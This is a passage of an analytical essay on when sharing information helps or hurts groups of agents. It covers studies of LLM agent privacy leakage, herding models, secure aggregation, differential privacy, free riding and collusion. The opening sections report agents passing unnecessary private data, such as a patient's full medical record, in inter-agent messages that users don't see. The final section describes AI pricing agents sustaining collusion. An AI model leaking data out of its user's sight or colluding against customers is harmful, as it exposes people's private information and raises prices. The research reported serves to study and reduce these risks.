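*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then gave its user an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing. In the paper's 1,000 scenarios, run on older models such as GPT-4o, messages between agents leaked sensitive information unnecessary to the task 68.8% of the time. Final answers did so 27.2% of the time, compared with 43.2% for agents working alone. Dividing the work made final answers leak less often but moved the leaks to messages that users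 don't normally see.

El Yagoubi and colleagues count these messages as leaks even inside one organisation. They cite data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should limit internal sharing to what a task needs, which they find in European, American and Quebec privacy law. Copying every document to every agent is hard to reconcile with that principle, since the group needs only the parts relevant to the state.

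Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, reran 485 of the scenarios with more agents and different connections between them. The share of scenarios with a leak somewhere hardly changed, at just over 60%, but each added agent was another possible recipient. With no attacker present, private information reached one of the added agents in 35% of scenarios when six workers reported to one coordinator, and in 50% when seven agents formed a hierarchy. A noticeboard that everyone can read connects every agent to every other, which makes the network as dense as possible. Ogundoyin and Ikram note that *Topology Matters* (2025) had already found more leakage in denser networks when one agent deliberately probed for personal data.

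Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on 265 workplace tasks. Every task had a solution that required no improper disclosure. For example, an agent scheduling a meeting needs to know that a colleague is busy from ten to eleven, but not that she is seeing a doctor. All the agents had instructions to put privacy first. The averages across the eight models were:

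| Arrangement | Improper facts shared | Needed facts gathered | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees everything | 37% | 96% | 72% |
| One agent per user, with a coordinator | 26% | 70% | 49% |
| One agent per user, direct messages | 19% | 57% | 53% |

Splitting up the data reduced leaks largely because the agents shared less of everything. For every arrangement and model, at least 79% of runs either leaked something or missed a needed fact.

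The kind of fact leaked matters more for a disclosure rule than the total number. When one GPT-5.6 Sol agent saw everything, it passed on only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 36% of private details attached to a needed fact and 43% of facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. An agent required to disclose its evidence would mostly be handling the last two kinds.

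Gupta and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol agents a shared memory alongside their private ones. The agents gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the needed facts, but the share of restricted facts that reached someone who should not have them rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions.

Instructions alone are a weak safeguard. Ogundoyin and Ikram report that *MAGPIE* (2025) found leakage of up to 56% in negotiations even when agents were explicitly told what to keep secret. Their own remedy is a filter that checks who will receive each private item and disguises it only if that recipient has no right to it. The filter cut the leakage rate from 97% to 29%, about as much as deleting every private item it detected would have, but it let through 94% of the permitted disclosures, compared with 21% under deletion. Nearly all the remaining leaks were private items the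 filter had failed to detect.

Removing the private items may not be enough if readers can work them out from what is left. Ogundoyin and Ikram searched about 179,000 messages and combinations of messages for secrets that a reader could piece together, and confirmed none. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), however, answers from several agents that were harmless separately revealed a secret when combined. The researchers had built each scenario so that the answers would fit together, and they gave the attacker a correct plan for questioning the agents. These conditions favour an attacker, but a group that pools evidence to infer what no member could infer alone resembles them more closely than ordinary office messaging does.

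Withholding information can also harm users. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), groups of five assistants with private calendars scheduled a series of meetings, and some existing appointments were much more disruptive to move than others. GPT-5.4 Mini revealed about a third as much about its users' calendars as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, and its users suffered more than three times as much avoidable disruption. Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less than GPT-5.4 Mini and scheduled the same share of its meetings, yet its users suffered the least disruption, although it played fewer games. So how much an agent discloses matters less than whether it discloses the facts the others need.

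### Showing each signal to a few agents

If agents can't be trusted to filter what they see, a designer can limit how many of them see each signal. In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Jain and Krishnamurthy analyze how such a limit affects a group's accuracy. They treat each agent as a language model joined to a Bayesian calculator. The language model reduces a private text to a few features, such as whether a comment threatens violence. The calculator combines those features with the public belief and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Later agents see the action and, under limited sharing, the features.

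In one example, agents read a user's posts in turn and decide whether the user spreads hate speech. Each agent's reading is right 80% of the time, so it shifts the odds by a factor of four. Once the public belief in either answer passes 80%, the odds exceed four to one, and no single reading can reverse them. Learning therefore continues only while the public belief in hate speech is between 20% and 80%. In one of two sample runs, the agents settled on the wrong answer.

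Suppose each reading also goes to the next L agents. An agent then has L + 1 readings, and if they all point the same way, they shift the odds by a factor of 4 to the power L + 1. Learning stops only when the public belief outweighs all of them. That belief must reach 94.1% when L = 1, 98.5% when L = 2, and 99.9% when L = 4.

The public belief crosses one of the limits after finitely many agents, and the agents then herd. While the belief is inside the limits, different readings still lead to different actions, so each old action that enters the public record moves the belief by an appreciable amount. A belief formed by Bayes' rule must eventually settle, and it can't settle inside the limits because it keeps moving by that much there.

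Despite this theorem, limited sharing can keep the risk of a wrong herd low. If each private signal reaches just two later agents, the chance of a wrong herd is at most 1.5%, because a correctly calculated belief of 98.5% is wrong 1.5% of the time. Many groups could accept that risk, and each signal would have two readers instead of hundreds. The figure assumes that the signals are independent and that agents allow for the overlap between successive actions, which arises because neighbouring agents act partly on the same signals.

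### Choosing when to stop sharing

Another way to limit exposure is to have agents share every signal for a while and then stop. In Jain and Krishnamurthy's model, a controller watches for one critical state, such as a bad product, and decides when sharing stops. While sharing is on, each agent's public answer is its own signal, even if the public belief points the other way. Once the bad state looks likely enough, the controller turns sharing off and deliberately lets the agents herd, so each one gives the answer that the public belief favours.

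The controller picks the stopping point that minimises the total of four penalties, with later ones discounted. The first is for mistakes agents make while they report raw signals instead of their best guesses. The second is for each step that passes without an announcement when the product is bad. The third is for announcing that a good product is bad. The fourth is for any mistake in the public belief when sharing ends, because all later agents will repeat it.

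Jain and Krishnamurthy's simulation of product reviews sets the penalty at 10 for each step of delay, 50 for a false alarm and 1 for an ordinary mistake. Signals are right 70% of the time, and later penalties are discounted by 1% per step. If the odds start even and the reviews never run out, the total penalty is lowest when sharing stops as soon as bad signals lead good ones by two, which puts the public belief that the product is bad at 84%. Bad signals eventually reach that lead for every bad product, but they also reach it for 18% of good products, which the group then wrongly condemns.

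Agents who share nothing, and follow their own signals at ties, herd on the wrong answer 15.5% of the time whether the product is good or bad. With these penalties, timed sharing stops the group from accepting bad products but makes it slightly more likely to condemn good ones. If the false-alarm penalty is 1,000 instead of 50, it is better to wait until bad signals outnumber good ones by four, and the group then condemns only 3% of good products.

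Most good products never reach the stopping point, so the rule also makes agents disclose signals about them indefinitely. If the controller is looking for hateful users, the agents keep analysing and sharing the comments of mostly innocent people. Although Jain and Krishnamurthy present the rule as a balance between privacy and herding, their formula has no separate term for privacy, and they leave the measurement of privacy loss to future work. Adding a penalty for each disclosed signal would give the controller a reason to add a second stopping point, at which the group accepts that the product is good.

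The best rule is provably a threshold if three conditions hold. The states must have a ranking in which every action incurs a greater loss in a worse state. The advantage of stopping over continuing must be greatest in the critical state. And the signals must follow the same ranking, which for two states means that each signal is more likely in the state it points to. The simulation violates the first condition, because calling a product bad incurs no loss if it is bad and some loss if it is good, but the best rule is still a threshold. With two states, a threshold is a single number. The controller can find it without knowing how accurate the signals are, by trying slightly higher and lower values and moving in the direction that reduces the loss.

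Agents supplied by outside companies may refuse to give an answer they think is probably wrong, so in a second version the controller pays them. On the street, the third household is 57% sure that the newcomer is good, even though its own report is unfavourable. If choosing the right roofer is worth £100, the household must be paid about £13 to follow its own report and refuse him. The price rises as the public belief gets stronger, while each further signal is worth less. Jain and Krishnamurthy show that, with two states, two actions and a similar condition on the costs, the controller should stop paying once the public belief in one particular state is strong enough. In their simulation, a well-chosen threshold gave at least 90% correct answers at moderate expense. However, the money goes to the agent rather than to the person whose comment the agent read.

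The tests on real text support the account of herding better than they support the stopping rule. For hate speech, Jain and Krishnamurthy used 40,000 annotated comments to build artificial users, each either harmless or hateful at one of five intensities. When the agents initially put the probability that a user was harmless at 41% or more, they settled on "harmless" after a few comments, whatever the truth. For product quality, a language model read Amazon reviews and answered questions such as whether the reviewer mentioned a defect, and its answers broadly matched the star ratings. But the test of the stopping rule assumed an accuracy of 70% instead of measuring it from those answers. The paper's text and a figure caption also contradict each other on whether the lowest-cost thresholds meant a longer or a shorter period of sharing.

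### Pooling only the total

When households on a street have independent reports, the decision depends only on the sum of their log-likelihood ratios. *Secure aggregation* lets them calculate that sum without revealing their individual numbers, so no household needs to disclose what it heard.

Count a favourable report as +1 and an unfavourable one as −1, and suppose three households hold +1, −1 and +1. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its entry and the other subtracts. If the first and second households agree on 40, the first and third on 15, and the second and third on 72, they post:

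| Household | Report | Random numbers | Posted entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | +40 + 15 | 56 |
| Second | −1 | −40 + 72 | 31 |
| Third | +1 | −15 − 72 | −86 |

The entries add up to the true total, 1, because each random number is added once and subtracted once. In a real system the random numbers come from a huge range and the sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so nobody can learn anything about a report from its entry alone. The same method works for reports of different strengths if each household uses its log-likelihood ratio as its report.

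The total can still reveal individual reports. If three households report and the total is +3, all three reports were favourable. With only two households, each can subtract its own report to learn the other's. If households publish a new total after each report, the change from the previous total reveals the latest report. Secure aggregation therefore suits a committee whose members report all at once better than people who act in turn. On a long street, households could publish a total after every ten reports, but the first few households' choices would still usually reveal what they heard.

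Summing log-likelihood ratios also fails when pieces of evidence are informative only in combination. Alice's and Bob's coins each have a log-likelihood ratio of zero, so the sum is zero even though the two coins together are informative. A sum can also count the same evidence twice. If two households telephoned the same customer, the total counts her twice, and nobody can remove the duplicate from the total alone.

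The most serious weakness is that a liar leaves no trace. A cousin of the newcomer can enter +20 and outvote nineteen honest neighbours. Cryptographic proofs can show that an entry is either +1 or −1 without revealing which, and so limit the cousin to one report's worth of damage, but they can't show that the entry matches what the customer said. An auditor with access to an automatic log can compare it with an agent's report only if the report is visible, and ordinary peer prediction needs individual reports to score. If the newcomer's roofs leak in the first hard winter, people with an open noticeboard can look up who vouched for him, whereas people who saw only a total have nobody to question. (The secrecy does have one advantage here. A cousin who offers a household £100 for a favourable report can't easily check that he got one.)

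### Adding noise to each report

The other alternative, *randomised response*, leaves every report on the board but makes each one deniable. A household posts its true report with a fixed probability and the opposite otherwise. The usual measure of protection is *differential privacy*. At level ε, changing the true report can change the probability of any post by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 1, that factor is 2.72, and the household posts the truth 73% of the time.

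If noise flips each report with probability 0.27 before it is posted, a report that was right 70% of the time becomes right 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27, or 59%, of the time. The probability that the majority is wrong halves with about every eight open reports, but it takes about forty noisy reports to halve it.

The group can avoid most of this expense by combining noise with secure aggregation. Random noise added once to the total, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 reports, protects each household just as well at ε = 1. The difference is large even for an error rate of 5%:

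| What the group sees | Reports needed for about 5% error |
|---|---|
| Every true report | 15 |
| The total, with noise added once | 21 |
| Every report, with noise added to each | 77 |

However, the households must either trust someone to add that noise honestly or use a protocol to generate it together. They don't need that trust if each household adds noise to its own report.

Noise doesn't protect a household that answers the same question repeatedly, since after ten posts with fresh noise the more frequent answer is very probably the true one. It also doesn't protect a source that many households share. If all of them telephoned the same customer, the majority of their noisy posts reveals what she said, even though each household can deny its own post. A household can also lie and blame the noise for its false post. This simple form of differential privacy works for a yes-or-no report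 but not for a page of text. For messages between language-model agents, *LCGuard* (2026) compared several defences and found that one based on differentially private noise improved privacy but made the agents less useful.

Noise has stranger effects when agents share recommendations instead of signals and can see what others have shared. *Privacy-Aware Sequential Learning* (Liu and Rahimian, 2025) studies an employer that asks staff in turn whether to adopt an AI tool and randomly flips some of their answers before posting them. Each employee's signal is their own experience of the tool, and they also see the earlier posts. When signals are right 70% of the time and employees follow their own signal at ties, the group ends in the right cascade 84.5% of the time without noise. By the paper's formula, this falls to 75.4% at ε = 1.

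Weaker privacy can also make decisions worse. At ε = 1, a cascade starts when one answer leads by three posts. As ε rises and privacy weakens, each post becomes more reliable, until at about 1.16 a lead of two is enough. The cascade then starts sooner but on less evidence, and the chance that it is right drops from 78% to 70%. Liu and Rahimian also allow for people who won't take part unless the protection is strong enough. If the highest ε people will accept is spread evenly between 0 and 5, then 80% take part at ε = 1 but only 40% at ε = 3. A moderate level of noise can therefore produce a decision sooner than either extreme.

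With normally distributed signals, noise can speed up learning. Liu and Rahimian's mechanism flips a recommendation most often when the employee's signal is close to the point where the recommendation would change. Signals that fit a correct consensus are far from that point, so the mechanism rarely flips those employees' recommendations. If the consensus is wrong, more signals lie near the point, so more employees post recommendations that disagree with it. An unbroken run of agreement is therefore better evidence for the consensus than it would be without the noise. The public log-likelihood ratio grows in proportion to log n, where n is the number of posts, instead of the square root of log n. When employees' privacy levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it grows as fast as the fourth root of n.

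Disclosing the signals themselves still works better than all of these, because the ratio then grows in proportion to n. This remains true on the street when the signals are noisy. If each household uses the coin to randomize its customer's report and posts the result, regardless of what it plans to do about its own roof, a cascade can't stop evidence from accumulating. At ε = 1, the majority of fifteen such posts is right more than 75.4% of the time, the accuracy that noisy recommendations eventually reach, and it keeps improving as more households post.

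## When does disclosure damage coordination or the search for information?

So far, every household has already had a customer's report to post on the noticeboard. But a household has to track down a former customer to get one, and it may not bother if it can read its neighbours' reports. The evidence then never gets collected, whereas the residents who stayed away from the council meeting had evidence but kept it to themselves.

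### Free riding on other people's calls

Suppose good and bad newcomers are equally common, choosing the right roofer is worth £1,000 to each household, and calling a former customer takes time worth £5. A call raises the first household's chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 70%, which is worth £200, so the household calls and posts the report.

The second household reads the post and is already 70% likely to choose correctly. Its own call could only confirm the first report or cancel it, so it would gain nothing by calling and doesn't. Every later household is in the same position, so a street of a thousand households produces only one report. Ten more calls, costing £50 in total, would have given the remaining 989 households a 92% chance of choosing correctly, a gain of about £220,000.

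Even without the noticeboard, the second household wouldn't call, because the first household's scaffolding reveals its report. If the households couldn't see each other at all, they would make a thousand calls and still be right only 70% of the time. Disclosure does no damage compared with either case, but it fails to produce the pooled evidence it was meant to provide.

The example also depends on each household reaching only one customer. A household that can make several calls might phone a second customer and, if the two reports conflict, a third. That raises its accuracy from 70% to 78.4% for an average of 1.4 extra calls, which is worthwhile if each call costs no more than about £59. Free riding then starts later, when the household's own gain no longer covers the cost of the next call, although that call might still help hundreds of neighbours.

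One remedy combines the board with Banerjee's proposal to hide the early choices. If the first eleven households have to choose unseen, before the board opens, each decides for itself. They are right 70% of the time, as they would have been with an open board, and ten of them are £5 worse off. Every later household can read eleven reports.

*Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) summarises another option for committees, a scheme by Gershkov and Szentes (2009) in which a planner asks randomly chosen voters, one at a time, to gather a signal and report it. The planner can stop once the evidence is strong enough, so nobody gathers a signal that could no longer change the decision. Li (2001) considered committees that commit in advance to a conservative rule, one that demands more evidence than they will want to require once they have seen the evidence. The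 best such rule outperforms the rule that looks best afterwards, because members who know that weak evidence will not be enough have a reason to gather more.

The most optimistic result is from Larionov, Pham and colleagues (2022). *First Best Implementation with Costly Information Acquisition* proves that with four or more agents, a principal can carry out any decision rule as if it knew the state, while the agents spend nothing on information. The principal asks each agent to acquire a signal that is uninformative alone but reveals the state when combined with any other agent's signal.

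Such signals could be built from a clock face numbered 0 to 4. The state is 1 if the newcomer is good and 0 if he is bad, and the step is a secret number drawn at random from the clock. The first agent's signal is the state plus one step, the second's is the state plus two steps, and so on, counting round the clock. If the newcomer is good and the step is 3, the four signals are 4, 2, 0 and 3. Each signal is equally likely to be any number in either state, but anyone who sees two of them can work out the step and the state. If one agent lies, the other three signals still fit a single step and state, so the principal can identify the liar and ignore the false number. With only three agents, the principal could tell that somebody had lied but not who.

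The agents spend nothing because Larionov and colleagues assume that a signal independent of the state costs nothing. They defend this with the example of competing data firms, which charge only for how informative each signal is. But someone has to know the state to produce these signals, and nobody on the street does. When agents have ordinary signals that are independent given the state, like the customers' reports, earlier work by Li and by Nicola Persico shows that the ideal outcome cannot be achieved. Paying for the calls would probably work better on the street, if real calls can be told from invented ones.

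### When nobody tries the newcomer

A newcomer with no former customers poses a different problem, because the street can learn about him only if somebody hires him. Kremer and colleagues study choices of this kind, and one of their examples fits the street well. The old firm's work is worth between −£1,000 and £5,000 to a household, and the newcomer's between −£5,000 and £5,000, with every value in each range equally likely. The average is therefore £2,000 for the old firm and zero for the newcomer. The quality of each one's work is the same on every roof, so a single job reveals it.

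Suppose all results are public. The first household hires the old firm. The second tries the newcomer only if the old firm's work had negative value, which happens one time in six. Otherwise every household hires the old firm forever, even if the newcomer is better.

Now suppose a planner sees the results but tells each household only whom to hire. The planner recommends the newcomer to the second household whenever the old firm's work was worth less than £1,000. On hearing this recommendation, the household can infer that the old firm is worth between −£1,000 and £1,000, so its average value is zero. The newcomer's average value is also zero, so the household is willing to try him. This doubles the chance of a trial to one in three.

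The third household may receive the same recommendation for two reasons. Perhaps the second household tried the newcomer and he was better. Or perhaps the old firm's work was worth a little over £1,000 and the planner wants a trial. The household can't tell which, and the chance of the first makes up for the risk of the second as long as the planner orders no trial when the old firm is worth more than about £2,460. This limit rises with each household, and by the sixth the planner can arrange a trial however good the old firm is. (These limits follow from the paper's general formula. Its own worked example puts the third household's limit at £3,230 and finishes with the fourth household, which the formula doesn't support.)

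Once a trial has taken place, later households hire the better of the two roofers, which is worth £2,600 on average, compared with £2,250 when all results are public. Part of this gain comes at the expense of the second household, which would have been about £80 better off on average if it had seen the old firm's result. Kremer and colleagues prove that the number of households that might have to experiment stays below a fixed limit however long the street is, so the average loss per household shrinks towards zero as the street gets longer. They also report that the navigation service Waze sometimes sends a driver down a road because it has no information about that road.

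This scheme needs more secrecy than most groups could manage, because households must not see earlier choices or results. They must also trust the planner to follow the announced policy. A subsidy could achieve the same thing without secrecy. If every result were public, a subsidy of at most £5,000 would persuade one household to try the newcomer, and on a street of a thousand households the trial would bring in about £350,000 on average. A planner who keeps results secret can also use subsidies, and Kremer and colleagues conclude that the planner should spend all the money on getting the second household to experiment.

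In *Designing Social Learning*, Smirnov and Starkov (2024) remove the planner and let buyers decide what to put in their reviews. Buyers think only of themselves when they buy, but afterwards want to help future buyers. Even so, fully honest reviews are not optimal.

If a product costs 1 and is worth 3 on average when its quality is high and nothing when it is low, people buy it if they think the chance of high quality is at least one in three. Suppose a reviewer's experience leads her to put that chance at 32%. If she reports this exactly, the next person won't buy, no further reviews appear, and sales stop permanently. If he did buy, he would lose only 0.04 on average, and his review might show that the product is good. She would therefore like him to buy it, although he wouldn't if he knew what she knows.

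She can't simply exaggerate, because readers would learn to discount her praise. Her best policy is to report clearly good and clearly bad experiences truthfully, and to give the same vague verdict whenever an experience leaves her estimate slightly above or below one in three. A reader who sees the vague verdict puts the chance at exactly one in three, which is just high enough to buy. When the band of experiences that get this verdict is narrow, the benefit of the extra purchases grows in proportion to the band's width, while the harm from vagueness grows only with the square of the width. Underrating a slightly good product does harm only if it tips a later buyer who was already near the threshold for buying, so the mistakes are both rare and small.

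Requiring reviewers to disclose their exact experience would rule out this policy and leave buyers as a whole worse off. Smirnov and Starkov extend the argument to science, suggesting that researchers should sometimes suppress mildly negative results that would put others off a promising topic. In their model, the benefit of doing so outweighs the loss of information to later researchers. But the model has a single threshold for everyone. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug may need the mildly negative trial that would have discouraged another laboratory, and a funder can publish that trial and still pay for the next one. Smirnov and Starkov also mention a proposal by Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser (1999) to pay people for evaluating products.

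### Too much weight on what everyone can see

Publishing information can also hurt people who have good evidence of their own, if they care about matching each other. Suppose many fund managers each estimate a company's value. Each wants to be right but also close to the others, because clients compare them. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, give the second aim a weight of r and the first a weight of 1 − r. Every manager sees the same public estimate y and has a private estimate x. The *precision* of an estimate, which is one divided by the variance of its error, is α for the public estimate and β for each private one. The errors in the private estimates are independent.

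In the only equilibrium, each manager chooses

(αy + (1 − r)βx) / (α + (1 − r)β)

A manager who cared only about being right would weight the two estimates by their precisions, α and β. But all the managers see the public estimate, so it also helps predict what the others will say. A manager who wants to match them therefore multiplies the private estimate's relative weight by 1 − r. If the two estimates are equally precise and r is 3/4, the public one gets 80% of the weight instead of 50%.

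Any error in the public estimate then pulls everyone in the same direction. Morris and Shin judge the outcome only by how close the managers are to the truth, because in their model one manager's gain from matching the others is another's loss. The average squared error is

(α + (1 − r)²β) / (α + (1 − r)β)²

With r at 3/4 and private precision at 1, this gives:

| Public precision | Weight on public estimate | Average squared error | Error with accurate weights |
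|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 33% | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The managers are less accurate with a poor public estimate than with none. A small improvement in public precision does harm whenever α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r), which is possible only when r is above one half.

Many people took this as a case against openness in central banks. Svensson (2006) argued in a comment, also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, that the model in fact supports openness. Since (2r − 1)(1 − r) is never larger than 1/8, more public precision can do harm only if the public estimate is less than an eighth as precise as a single manager's private one. Central banks spend far more on data than any one firm does, and Svensson cites evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts are better than private ones. Publishing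 the estimate is also better than withholding it whenever α is above (2r − 1)β, which is always true if the public estimate is as precise as a private one.

Morris, Shin and Tong replied to Svensson in *Social Value of Public Information*. They accepted these conclusions but pointed out that the second test is hard to pass when managers care mostly about matching each other. If r is 0.95, the public estimate must be at least 90% as precise as a private one. They also gave an example in which private estimates share an error, such as mistaken conventional wisdom, and one of the central bank's two sources contains the same error. When the two sources are equally noisy, the managers' average squared error is 0.39 if the bank publishes its best estimate from both, and 0.35 if it ignores the flawed source. Svensson thinks it more realistic to treat the flawed source as an average of many private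 estimates, which would be much less noisy. The managers' error is then 0.20 when the bank uses both sources.

The case against publication is stronger if the central bank can also act on its information. James and Lawler (2007) find that publication is then always undesirable in a modified version of the model. This gives institutions that act on behalf of everybody a reason to be cautious about publishing, but a street has no such institution, and its households can benefit from information only if they see it.

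Forced disclosure mostly avoids this harm because it publishes the private estimates. If all the managers' estimates go on a board, nobody has private evidence left to neglect. They all choose the pooled estimate, and matching each other no longer conflicts with being right. Morris and Shin show that more precise public information always helps when agents have no private information, and that agents reach the best possible outcome if everyone knows the state. Even publishing one manager's estimate helps in their model, since it is as precise as the others' private ones.

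Partial disclosure is riskier, especially when the group adds noise to protect privacy. A yes-or-no report with noise at ε = 1 carries roughly a fifth as much information as the same report without noise. If the same held for the managers in the table, publishing one such estimate would raise their average error to about 1.3, while publishing three would lower it to about 0.9. The committee members in Kawamura and Vlaseros's experiment faced a similar risk when they saw an expert's signal but not each other's.

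The harm also depends on what the group is trying to achieve. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) confirms for a broad class of models that people who gain by acting alike respond more strongly to public information. But if acting alike benefits the group as a whole, as when firms all adopt one technical standard, the group may need that strong response. Svensson notes that other researchers who changed the model to include such a group benefit found that more public information raises welfare.

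### Revealing a weak position

In a negotiation, disclosing private information can hurt the party that discloses it. A contractor who proves that it could do a job for £8,000 may be offered no more than that. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies agents in this position, who would prefer to keep the other party at least partly uninformed. An agent that can choose which evidence to show may do very well, but in some equilibria it ends up worse off than if it had no evidence to show. A rule that forces it to show everything leaves it with the worst terms it would accept.

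Secrecy can harm both sides, though. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries disputing territory. The first offers a split, and if the second refuses, they fight. The first doesn't know whether the second's army is weak or strong. The second could let inspectors in to prove its strength, but the inspectors would also discover which of two places is its weak point, and the first country could then attack it there.

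To see why they fight, suppose the territory is worth 1 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong second country wins 70% of the time and a weak one 30%, so war is worth 0.6 to a strong country and 0.2 to a weak one. If the first country thinks there is only a 20% chance that the second is strong, it does best to offer 0.2. A weak country accepts and a strong one fights, although both sides would prefer any split that gives a strong country between 0.6 and 0.8. Inspection doesn't help, because once the first country knows that the second is strong, it will offer only 0.6. The second country would gain nothing over fighting and would have exposed its weak point.

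In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side commits to a policy that depends on the other side's policy. The second country might commit to admitting inspectors only if the first country's policy rules out a sneak attack and offers 0.7 to a strong opponent. Both sides do better than they would by fighting, and neither has to go first.

In the general version, every agent submits a device that can read the other agents' devices. If all the devices match an agreed plan, the agents disclose their private information and carry out the plan. If one agent's device doesn't match, the others share information only among themselves and act to hold down that agent's payoff. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this can sustain every efficient outcome that leaves each agent at least as well off as it would be under that punishment. Ordinary disclosure, in which agents can prove what they know but can't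 make the proof conditional, doesn't guarantee this.

Software agents could use programs as their devices, but two programs that each wait for the other's decision might run forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, using a shared source of randomness so that all the programs do so together. This makes the programs slightly exploitable. If the probability is 1%, an agent can gain at most about 2% of the highest possible payoff by cheating.

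A bigger difficulty is that showing another agent your program may also reveal your secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a sealed environment, where they can inspect each other fully but report back only what the programs agree to disclose. They acknowledge that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough for this. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) likewise objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible.

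Sealed reports achieve part of the effect if the collector holds them until everybody has submitted one, because nobody then reveals anything to a member who gives nothing in return. But the collector controls only the exchange, so it can't stop the first country from attacking after reading the report.

### Helping rivals to collude

Better cooperation within a group can harm everyone outside it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which introduces a 2025 study of the risks from many AI agents acting at once, distinguishes three ways such systems can fail. Agents may fail to coordinate although they want the same thing, come into conflict because they want different things, or collude at the expense of others. Private information contributes to the first two failures, so disclosure can help with both, but it can make collusion worse.

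Suppose two roofers secretly agree to charge £12,000 for jobs that cost them £9,000. They split ten jobs a month, so each makes £15,000. One of them could quietly cut its price to £11,500, win all ten jobs and make £25,000. If the other roofer takes six months to work out why it has lost its customers, cheating brings in an extra £60,000, and the agreement will probably collapse. If a rule publishes every quotation at the end of each month, the cheat gains only £10,000 before the other roofer cuts its price too. Neither then has much reason to cheat, and customers go on paying £12,000. AI agents that set prices could read the published quotations and respond within seconds.

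The same two roofers might also know which tiles crack in a hard frost. Customers would gain if the roofers pooled that knowledge, so a disclosure rule for competitors could cover tests and failures but leave out current prices and bids.
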